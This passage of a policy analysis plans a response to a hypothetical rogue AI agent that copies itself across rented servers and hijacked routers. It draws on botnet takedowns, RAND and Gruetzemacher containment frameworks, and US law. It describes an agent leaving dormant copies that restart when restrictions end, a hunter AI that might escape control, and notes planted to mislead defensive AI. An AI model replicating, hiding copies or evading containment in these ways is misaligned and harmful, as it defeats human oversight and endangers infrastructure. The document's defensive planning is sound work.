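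Closing the route that Kimwolf used to spread did much to weaken it. The botnet had spread through a vulnerability in services that rent out home internet connections. After the security company Synthient published research on this in January 2026, dozens of those services fixed their networks. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), this helped break the botnet into much smaller pieces, which made its attacks far easier for network operators to manage.

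### How fast would removal have to be?

Suppose the number of copies doubles every T days when nobody interferes. It then grows at a rate of ln 2 / T a day, where ln 2 is about 0.693. If responders remove copies at a rate r, the number of copies after t days is:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((ln 2 / T − r) × t)

The number of copies falls only if the removal rate r is greater than ln 2 / T, where T is the doubling time. If the doubling time is three days, r must exceed 0.231 a day. This means removing about 21% of the copies each day, rather than 23.1%, because the rate applies to a number that shrinks as responders remove copies.

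| Doubling time | Share of copies to remove each day just to stop growth |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% |
| 3 days | 21% |
| 7 days | 9% |
| 30 days | 2% |

The Coreflood botnet is the most encouraging comparison. Contacts from American machines fell by a factor of about eight in nine days, halving about every three days. That pace would just offset the growth of an agent that doubled every three days, and would shrink one that doubled every week. But the FBI achieved it by sending the malware a stop command through its own command system, and many of the machines that stopped making contact were still infected.

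Conficker is a better guide to what happens when responders have to rely on owners to clean their machines. Estimates of its peak size vary, but even if it fell from 10 million machines to one million over six years, it shrank by only about 0.1% a day. Responders would need to clean machines around 200 times faster to stop the growth of an agent that doubled every three days, and about 90 times faster for one that doubled every week.

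Even if the authorities removed copies faster than the agent spread, eliminating it could take months. If an agent on 2 million devices doubled every three days, the authorities would need nearly four months to reduce it to one device by removing 30% of its copies a day. Removing 50% a day would take about a month.

A single large sweep would achieve little. If responders removed 90% of the copies and then stopped, the agent would need 3.3 doublings to recover, which would take 10 days at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. Hive Security reports that Kimwolf lost 600,000 devices and was back to 2 million within days. Hive Security is a weak source for this, but the claim is plausible because a botnet that fell from 2 million devices to 1.4 million would need only about half a doubling to recover.

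Like the earlier estimates of spread, the calculation assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines, which makes the defenders' job look harder than it is. Its other assumptions make the job look easier. It treats all copies as equally easy to find, although responders would remove the obvious ones first and then slow down. It also assumes that cleaned machines stay clean and that the agent doesn't change its behaviour.

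Responders can slow the agent's spread as well as remove copies faster. If they closed enough of the agent's ways in to stretch its doubling time from three days to six, the share they had to remove each day would fall from 21% to 11%. Fixing flaws and cancelling passwords could therefore help as much as doubling the size of the clean-up team. Responders should also start with copies that can spread, because a device that only stores files doesn't add to the growth.

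### If removal fails

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. It considers three options and finds none of them reliable.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, ordinary buildings might protect many of the computers inside, while the power grid could be badly damaged. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate.

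Shutting down the internet would avoid the nuclear risk, but nobody has a switch for it. Vermeer examines three methods:

- Large network companies could withdraw the routes that tell traffic where to go. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and many are abroad.
- The operators of the 13 root servers, which sit at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, could turn them off. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States, so this is more practical. But stored copies would keep many names working for about a day, and an agent could use numerical addresses directly.
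- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important buildings and key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, though private links and satellites would remain.

At best, any of these measures would contain the agent. Responders would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the internet. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose connections they depend on.

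The third option is to fight the agent with other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find the rogue and delete it. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue would have to scavenge for computing power. But a hunter with enough freedom to win might itself escape control, and restrictions tight enough to prevent that might make it lose. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, though still highly speculative. Against a modest agent on poorly protected routers, a hunter would not have to be very sophisticated. But a program that breaks into strangers' devices on its own would raise the same legal problems as any other clean-up, and it could spread well beyond the routers it was meant to clean.

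Vermeer's paper deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to one data centre or separating parts of a network. These are the most likely to help against an agent like the one in the invented case. Vermeer says options with less collateral damage would probably be better when responders can identify specific targets. The paper also recommends arranging coordination with other countries and companies before a crisis, since no drastic step one country can take alone is likely to be enough.

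Gruetzemacher's framework from May 2026 gives responders a ladder that begins with much smaller steps. For an agent that resists control, it has three classes of containment:

| Class | Measures | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using AI against the agent | Disruption to one data centre at most |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying the agent computing power, international action | Significant restrictions on important infrastructure |
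| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Catastrophic damage, accepted only to prevent something worse |

One of the framework's scenarios, the "ARA swarm" (autonomous replication and adaptation), closely resembles the invented case. Many fairly unsophisticated agents spread over cloud servers and consumer devices. Each is easy to deal with, but removing all of them is difficult because there are so many and they copy themselves so readily. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down data centres and networks may miss agents on consumer devices the authorities can't easily reach.

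The framework would be more useful to responders with a class between Class 0 and Class 1. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too large for measures at one data centre will usually need much wider restrictions, and that few incidents will involve only two or three data centres. An agent on servers at three hosting providers would be one of those few. Responders could pause its servers without closing any data centre, so the damage would fit Class 0, but the work would need the international coordination of Class 1.

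A useful rule is to keep containment measures in place until somebody has removed the threat, because lifting them early lets the agent start again. An agent could leave parts of its weights on household devices, along with a small program that monitored the news and restarted the model when restrictions ended. Keeping the internet off until every such device was clean would be far too expensive a response to a small agent, but keeping a few servers paused and a set of stolen passwords cancelled would cost very little.

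Vermeer and Gruetzemacher disagree about when to use hunter AI. Vermeer presents it mainly as a way to fight an active rogue. Gruetzemacher thinks it would be more valuable after containment, because a hunter can't cut off power, networks or computing as quickly as the people who control them. Using it after containment seems more sensible, since the hunter would have more time to search for dormant copies and its operators could supervise it more closely.

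### Who could order a network shutdown?

In the United States, only the president could plausibly order a nationwide shutdown. The most likely legal basis would be the wartime power over wire communications in the Communications Act of 1934. Even without a war, the same law lets the president close radio stations or restrict devices that emit radio signals after proclaiming a public peril or another national emergency, which could cover mobile and satellite networks. No president has used the law to shut down the internet, and a court would probably hear challenges to such an order within days.

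Since 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security has had a procedure for coordinating shutdowns of mobile networks in smaller areas during a crisis. Its planners were worried that terrorists could set off bombs by phone. A shutdown could isolate a neighbourhood's phones, but not most home routers and TV boxes, which use cables.

Neither the FBI nor CISA could order a national shutdown on its own authority. Even a presidential order would leave foreign networks running. If the agent had copies abroad, it could wait there until the United States reconnected.

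### The hijacked devices in the invented case

The routers and cameras in the invented case are easier to handle than a full AI worm because most don't run the model. They receive commands from copies on the rented servers, so pausing those servers would leave most of the devices idle. The disk of a captured server might also contain a list of the devices and the methods the agent used to get in. If the American devices were in at least five districts, the FBI could ask one judge for a warrant to enter them and delete the agent's files. It would need help from foreign police for devices abroad. Meanwhile, the businesses could cancel every password the agent had stolen, which would make many of the stored restart files useless, even on devices nobody had cleaned. But if a copy survived at the foreign host, it could hijack the same routers again until their owners updated or replaced them.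 The agent would then be in Gruetzemacher's Class 0, or a little above it, and would not justify shutting down a national network.

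## What would a response plan without a developer contain?

When no developer controls the model, a response plan has to assign the developer's work to others. Hosting providers can stop servers, a public laboratory can study the model, and businesses can prepare to recover on their own. Officials already have most of the powers this requires, but they have not settled who will use them or when. The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that no federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

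### Naming a lead and rehearsing

CNAS proposes giving CAISI the lead on AI risks, setting up a working group on AI and national security under the NSC and the White House science office, preparing contingency plans for quick use, and holding regular exercises that include companies and non-profits. These measures mostly require staff time. If officials have already agreed who is in charge, they won't have to argue about it when an incident begins. CNAS adds that a practised response makes panic over a single failure less likely.

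But CAISI would still depend on the FBI for warrants, and a narrower change would bring most of the benefit. The FBI would still lead the search but would have to call a CAISI duty officer whenever investigators found a model's weights on a machine used in a break-in.

Rehearsals should start with much smaller clues than the attack in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. A useful rehearsal would give a bank, two hosting providers and several FBI offices one piece of evidence each, then measure how long they took to discover they were working on the same case. People attending a rogue-AI exercise would guess the answer at once, so the organisers should hide the case inside an ordinary fraud exercise.

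### Studying open models in advance

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. By June 2026 the department had published three, each weeks or months after the model's release.

Three days may be enough to measure whether a model can hack, but CAISI would have to run agents built on it on an imitation network for weeks to learn how they behave in their second week. Responders would otherwise ask the developer for this kind of information. The hardware is affordable. GLM-5, a Z.AI model with 744 billion parameters, takes up about 372 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. At $3 an hour per GPU, that server would cost $576 a day. People who can design the tests and interpret the results are much scarcer than the hardware.

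CAISI could learn a lot without testing every derivative of every model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, reports over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. CAISI could instead strip the safeguards from each leading model itself and study the result, which would be a better guide to the agent in the invented case than the publisher's original. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that a few thousand dollars of computing power is enough to strip the safeguards from one leading Chinese model. CAISI would need to guard its stripped copies, though a thief would gain little, since anyone could make one for the same price.

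CAISI should publish what the models can do so that businesses can prepare, but it should not publish its notes on how to stop them, because an agent that can search the web could read those notes.

### Emergency arrangements with hosting providers

The FBI already has an emergency procedure with banks. When a victim quickly reports a fraudulent transfer, an FBI team asks the receiving bank to freeze the money. In 2023 the team did this in about 3,000 cases, and banks froze $538 million of the $758 million at stake. The procedure works because the banks know who will call and what to do next.

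A similar arrangement for servers would need a contact at each host who answers at night, an agreed standard of evidence, and an agreed first step, such as pausing the server. The host would also need to know which server to pause. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) notes that the design of data centres makes it hard to pick out one tenant's misbehaving AI, and recommends that operators invest in tools for finding and isolating a single system.

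State and local officials and data-centre operators might not work out what to shut down in time unless they have prepared together. Firefighters can clearly cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson expects the situation to be much more complicated if the building only seems to be the source of a disruptive agent.

Some of these steps could be automatic. Gruetzemacher distinguishes circuit-breakers, which trigger automatically and reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading, from escalating measures that someone has to authorise. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents and escalation for an AI that works against its responders. A rogue agent may well do this, but pausing one suspicious server is no more disruptive or harder to reverse than a trading halt. A host could therefore pause a server automatically on strong evidence and leave larger steps to people.

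Attackers can also abuse an emergency channel. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who posed as police in forged emergency requests. An agent with a stolen police email account could try the same method to get a host to shut down a business that was defending itself. Hosts can guard against this by calling back on a number they already have, which takes a few minutes.

The arrangement would do nothing about a host that refuses to join. It would still be useful if only the large American providers and the main GPU rental companies took part, because an agent would have fewer places to run a large model.

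### Would limits on open weights help?

The House committees' joint report, published on 20 November 2026, argues that the government is repeating the mistake it made with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, argue that AI models will be harder to remove, because companies can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

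Their most worrying evidence is about hacking. In September an American AI company reported that the newest open model from Zhipu (also called Z.AI) could build complete attacks on software by itself. The company judged it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If that comparison is right, holding back the closed model gave defenders less than half a year to prepare.

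Technology companies had argued for open models in July. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, compares them to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet as well as military and federal systems. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatory companies by early August, including Amazon and OpenAI, and quotes the letter's warning that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail". In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

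The July attack on Hugging Face showed that the letter is right about closed models, but OpenAI could at least switch its models off. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* adds that attackers generally have the advantage even when defenders have the same models. Its example is a released pathogen, which could kill many people before an AI-designed vaccine was ready. Defenders are somewhat better off in computer security because they can use a new model to find flaws and send out fixes within days, though they still depend on people installing them.

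Both sides also have other interests. According to the Center for AI Safety, the letter's signatories include companies that use Chinese open models. The chairmen are worried about economic dependence on China as well as security.

For responding to an agent, the more important question is what limits could do about weights that are already public. The proposals vary in whom they would affect:

| Proposed limit | Likely effect on an agent that already has the weights |
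|---|---|
| Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | None, since the agent has no contract |
| Make companies list the models inside their products | Slight, because investigators could rule out some legitimate users |
| Hold companies liable for hosting Chinese models | Fewer places to download or rent the model openly |
| Sanction the publisher | None, unless the agent uses the publisher's service |
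| Delay the release of future models | None on this agent, but later agents might be weaker |

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the first two as the joint report's recommendations. Lawfare reports proposals for liability and the Treasury Secretary's comment that sanctions are "on the table". Liability would affect the agent most, but only if hosts could tell which model a customer was running. An agent using a false name wouldn't tell them, and copies would remain on foreign sites.

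Export controls have the same weakness. Khawam (2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*) argues that they can work only at the right chokepoints. Just Security objects that controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

Delaying future releases is the most defensible limit. If a publisher waited six months before releasing a much stronger model, software companies could spend that time using it to look for flaws in their products. But American law can't easily delay a Chinese release, and a rule that bound only American publishers would leave Chinese models as the best open ones. Beijing could impose its own delay, and the joint report says it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Limits could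 make later agents less capable, but a response plan has to assume that the weights are already out.

### Resilience and recovery

Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complicated system whose parts depend closely on each other, failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. AI agents make such systems more complicated and act faster than people can follow. Jackson concludes that prevention will sometimes fail and that society needs firebreaks to stop the damage from spreading.

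These firebreaks are fairly ordinary. A company can limit how many actions an outside agent may take in an hour, restrict what it can access, and keep a way to disconnect temporarily from other networks. Power companies can preserve manual controls. Emergency services can keep a second means of communication in case an agent disrupts the first.

Most of these measures work without anyone knowing who or what is behind an attack, which makes them especially useful against a rogue agent. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk. The only surviving copy of the company's central user directory was in an office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline. Maersk restored the directory from that copy and reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days. It was lucky that the copy survived, and it should have had an offline backup.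 But it didn't need to know who the attacker was to recover, and the White House only publicly blamed Russia eight months after the attack.

Backups and manual systems cost money every year, even if no agent ever attacks. Jackson also describes a weakest-link problem, in which a business may see little point in protecting itself if a careless supplier can still bring it down. The suggested answers are cooperation between businesses, help from government, and insurance that rewards precautions. None of this stops the agent, which can move on to a less prepared victim, so a response plan needs containment as well as resilience.

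It can also make containment easier. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order a disruptive shutdown if they know people can cope with it. On a small scale, a hospital can let responders isolate its network if it can work from paper for a day, but will otherwise resist.

### AI for defence

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive AI tools can spread widely. Open models also have a more immediate benefit for responders, who can run them on their own servers, as Hugging Face did in July.

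The House committees recommend banning Chinese models from federal contract work, which might stop a contractor from using Z.AI's GLM to help the FBI analyse a seized disk. A badly written ban could even hinder tests of the model the agent itself was running. The committees presumably don't intend that, since their joint report also recommends systematic evaluation of Chinese models. An explicit exemption for testing and incident response would prevent both problems. The report's proposed American open-weight initiative would also help, once it produced models as good as the Chinese ones.

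An agent's notes might contain text that misleads the defensive AI analysing them or tells it to do something harmful. Responders should run the analysis on a machine with no outside connection and no useful passwords, and check important findings against the logs. These precautions slow the work, but it's still much faster than having people read everything.

### What 24 experts expected to work

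*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND Delphi study, which polled 24 experts in the United States over several rounds on 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the third round they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most.

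The experts' two favourite measures were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the next five to ten years.

This gives some support to voluntary arrangements with hosts and counts a little against limits on open weights. But the study was about how to give developers reasons to prevent a catastrophe, so it has almost no bearing on how to respond once an agent with no developer is loose. The experts also answered in January and February 2025, well before the July 2026 attack and the bills that followed, so they may now think federal action is more likely.

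Romanosky and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours, which protect researchers who look for risks in good faith. This suggestion also suits cases where no developer can respond. A researcher who tracks a rogue agent by probing hijacked machines could break computer-crime law, so a safe harbour with clear limits might give responders help they would otherwise lose.

### China's emergency planning

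China has gone further than the United States in including AI in its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a national plan from February 2025 that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide to emergencies at generative AI services. The guide has ten categories of incident, four severity levels and four phases of work: prevention, early warning, response and recovery.

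Under the guide, companies that provide AI services should prepare for emergencies, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly and review their response afterwards. A company can't do any of this for a copy running on someone else's server. TC260's separate safety framework acknowledges that people can misuse open-source models, but that acknowledgment doesn't assign the missing provider's duties to anyone.

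Zhang and colleagues would extend the Chinese system by requiring developers to commit in advance to safety measures for models that reach dangerous levels of ability. Their focus is prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They also find that European rules and American state rules are converging on similar policies for developers. A rogue agent built on public weights calls for an emergency response plan, and neither China nor the United States has one for that case.

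The United States could still learn from China, which handles AI incidents in the same four phases as other emergencies, so that recovery gets attention from the start. The United States has had its own severity scale for cyber incidents since 2016. If officials compared it with China's before a crisis, a message sent through the new US–China channel would be easier to interpret.

### A plan by time

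The following plan combines these proposals with powers that US officials and companies already have. Steps marked "Inference" follow from evidence about past incidents, experiments and current law rather than from a published proposal or established practice.

Before an incident:

| Step | Who acts | Power it rests on | Does the power exist now? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require the FBI to call CAISI when it finds model weights on a machine used in a break-in | The president | Authority to amend PPD-41 | Yes | Inference |
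| Test leading open models, including versions without safeguards | CAISI | Freedom to download public weights | Yes, but CAISI needs more staff | CNAS for testing; inference for stripped versions |
| Agree contacts, evidence and a pause procedure | FBI, CISA and hosts | Voluntary agreements and customer contracts | Yes | Inference |
| Rehearse with small, scattered clues | NSC, agencies and companies | Ordinary management powers | Yes | CNAS for exercises; inference for the scenario |
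| Keep manual fallbacks | Businesses and infrastructure operators | Control of their own systems | Yes | Jackson |

None of these steps needs a new law, though Congress would probably have to pay for the extra staff. The agreement with hosts should come first because it would also help against ordinary criminals, who are certain to test it.

In the first hours after a victim notices a break-in:

| Step | Who acts | Power it rests on | Does the power exist now? | Origin |
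|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the intruder, save the logs, and alert the host and the FBI | The victim | Control of its own systems | Yes | Established practice |
| Pause the server and preserve its disk and memory | The host | Customer contract | Yes, but officials need a court to compel it | Inference |
| Send preservation requests for all linked accounts | FBI | Stored Communications Act | Yes | Established practice |
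| Identify the model and compare it with earlier tests | CAISI | An FBI request, after a warrant or the account owner's consent | Yes, but nothing requires the FBI to ask | Inference |

Investigators who want to watch the first server before pausing it should first check that it isn't running the model. At the pace seen in the laboratory, one new copy every two and a half hours, a server left running for a day would produce nearly ten copies, and those would make more.

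In the first days:

| Step | Who acts | Power it rests on | Does the power exist now? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the break-ins as one significant incident and form a coordination group | FBI and CISA | PPD-41 | Yes | Established practice |
| Pause all known servers at the same time | Hosts, FBI and foreign police | Contracts, warrants and foreign law | Partly, because a foreign host may refuse | Inference |
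| Cancel stolen passwords and fix the flaws | Businesses, and CISA for federal civilian agencies | Control of their own systems; emergency directives | Partly, because CISA can't order businesses to act | Established practice |
| Tell Beijing that the model's origin doesn't imply Chinese involvement | The White House | US–China incident channel | On paper | Inference |

Pausing the servers simultaneously gives surviving copies less warning, but responders can't spend long arranging it, because an agent on 20 servers would add about eight copies an hour at the same laboratory pace. If one host hasn't answered within a few hours, the others should go ahead. In the invented case, this would probably mean pausing the servers at both US hosts while police were still trying to reach the foreign one.

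In the following weeks:

| Step | Who acts | Power it rests on | Does the power exist now? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's files from hijacked devices and warn the owners | FBI and internet providers | Rule 41 warrant | Yes in the United States, but not abroad | Established practice |
| Keep servers paused and passwords cancelled while searching for dormant copies | Hosts and businesses | Contracts and control of their own systems | Yes | Gruetzemacher |
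| Restore essential services first, from clean copies | Businesses and states, with advice from CISA | Control of their own systems | Yes | Established practice |
| Review what failed and publish the lessons | An independent board | Presidential or congressional authority | Yes, but no board appears to be active | CNAS |

With no developer to confirm that every copy has stopped, officials will have to decide when to end the response. They could end it in stages, first reconnecting the hospitals and businesses that would suffer most from staying offline, and keep looking for the agent's known methods and file fingerprints long after normal work has resumed. If the agent reappeared, the hosts would still have the contacts and evidence from the first response.

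The review is the easiest step to skip once the attack is over. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, used to investigate major cyber incidents, but DHS dismissed its members in January 2025 and the board has apparently not resumed work. The president could have DHS appoint new members without waiting for Congress.
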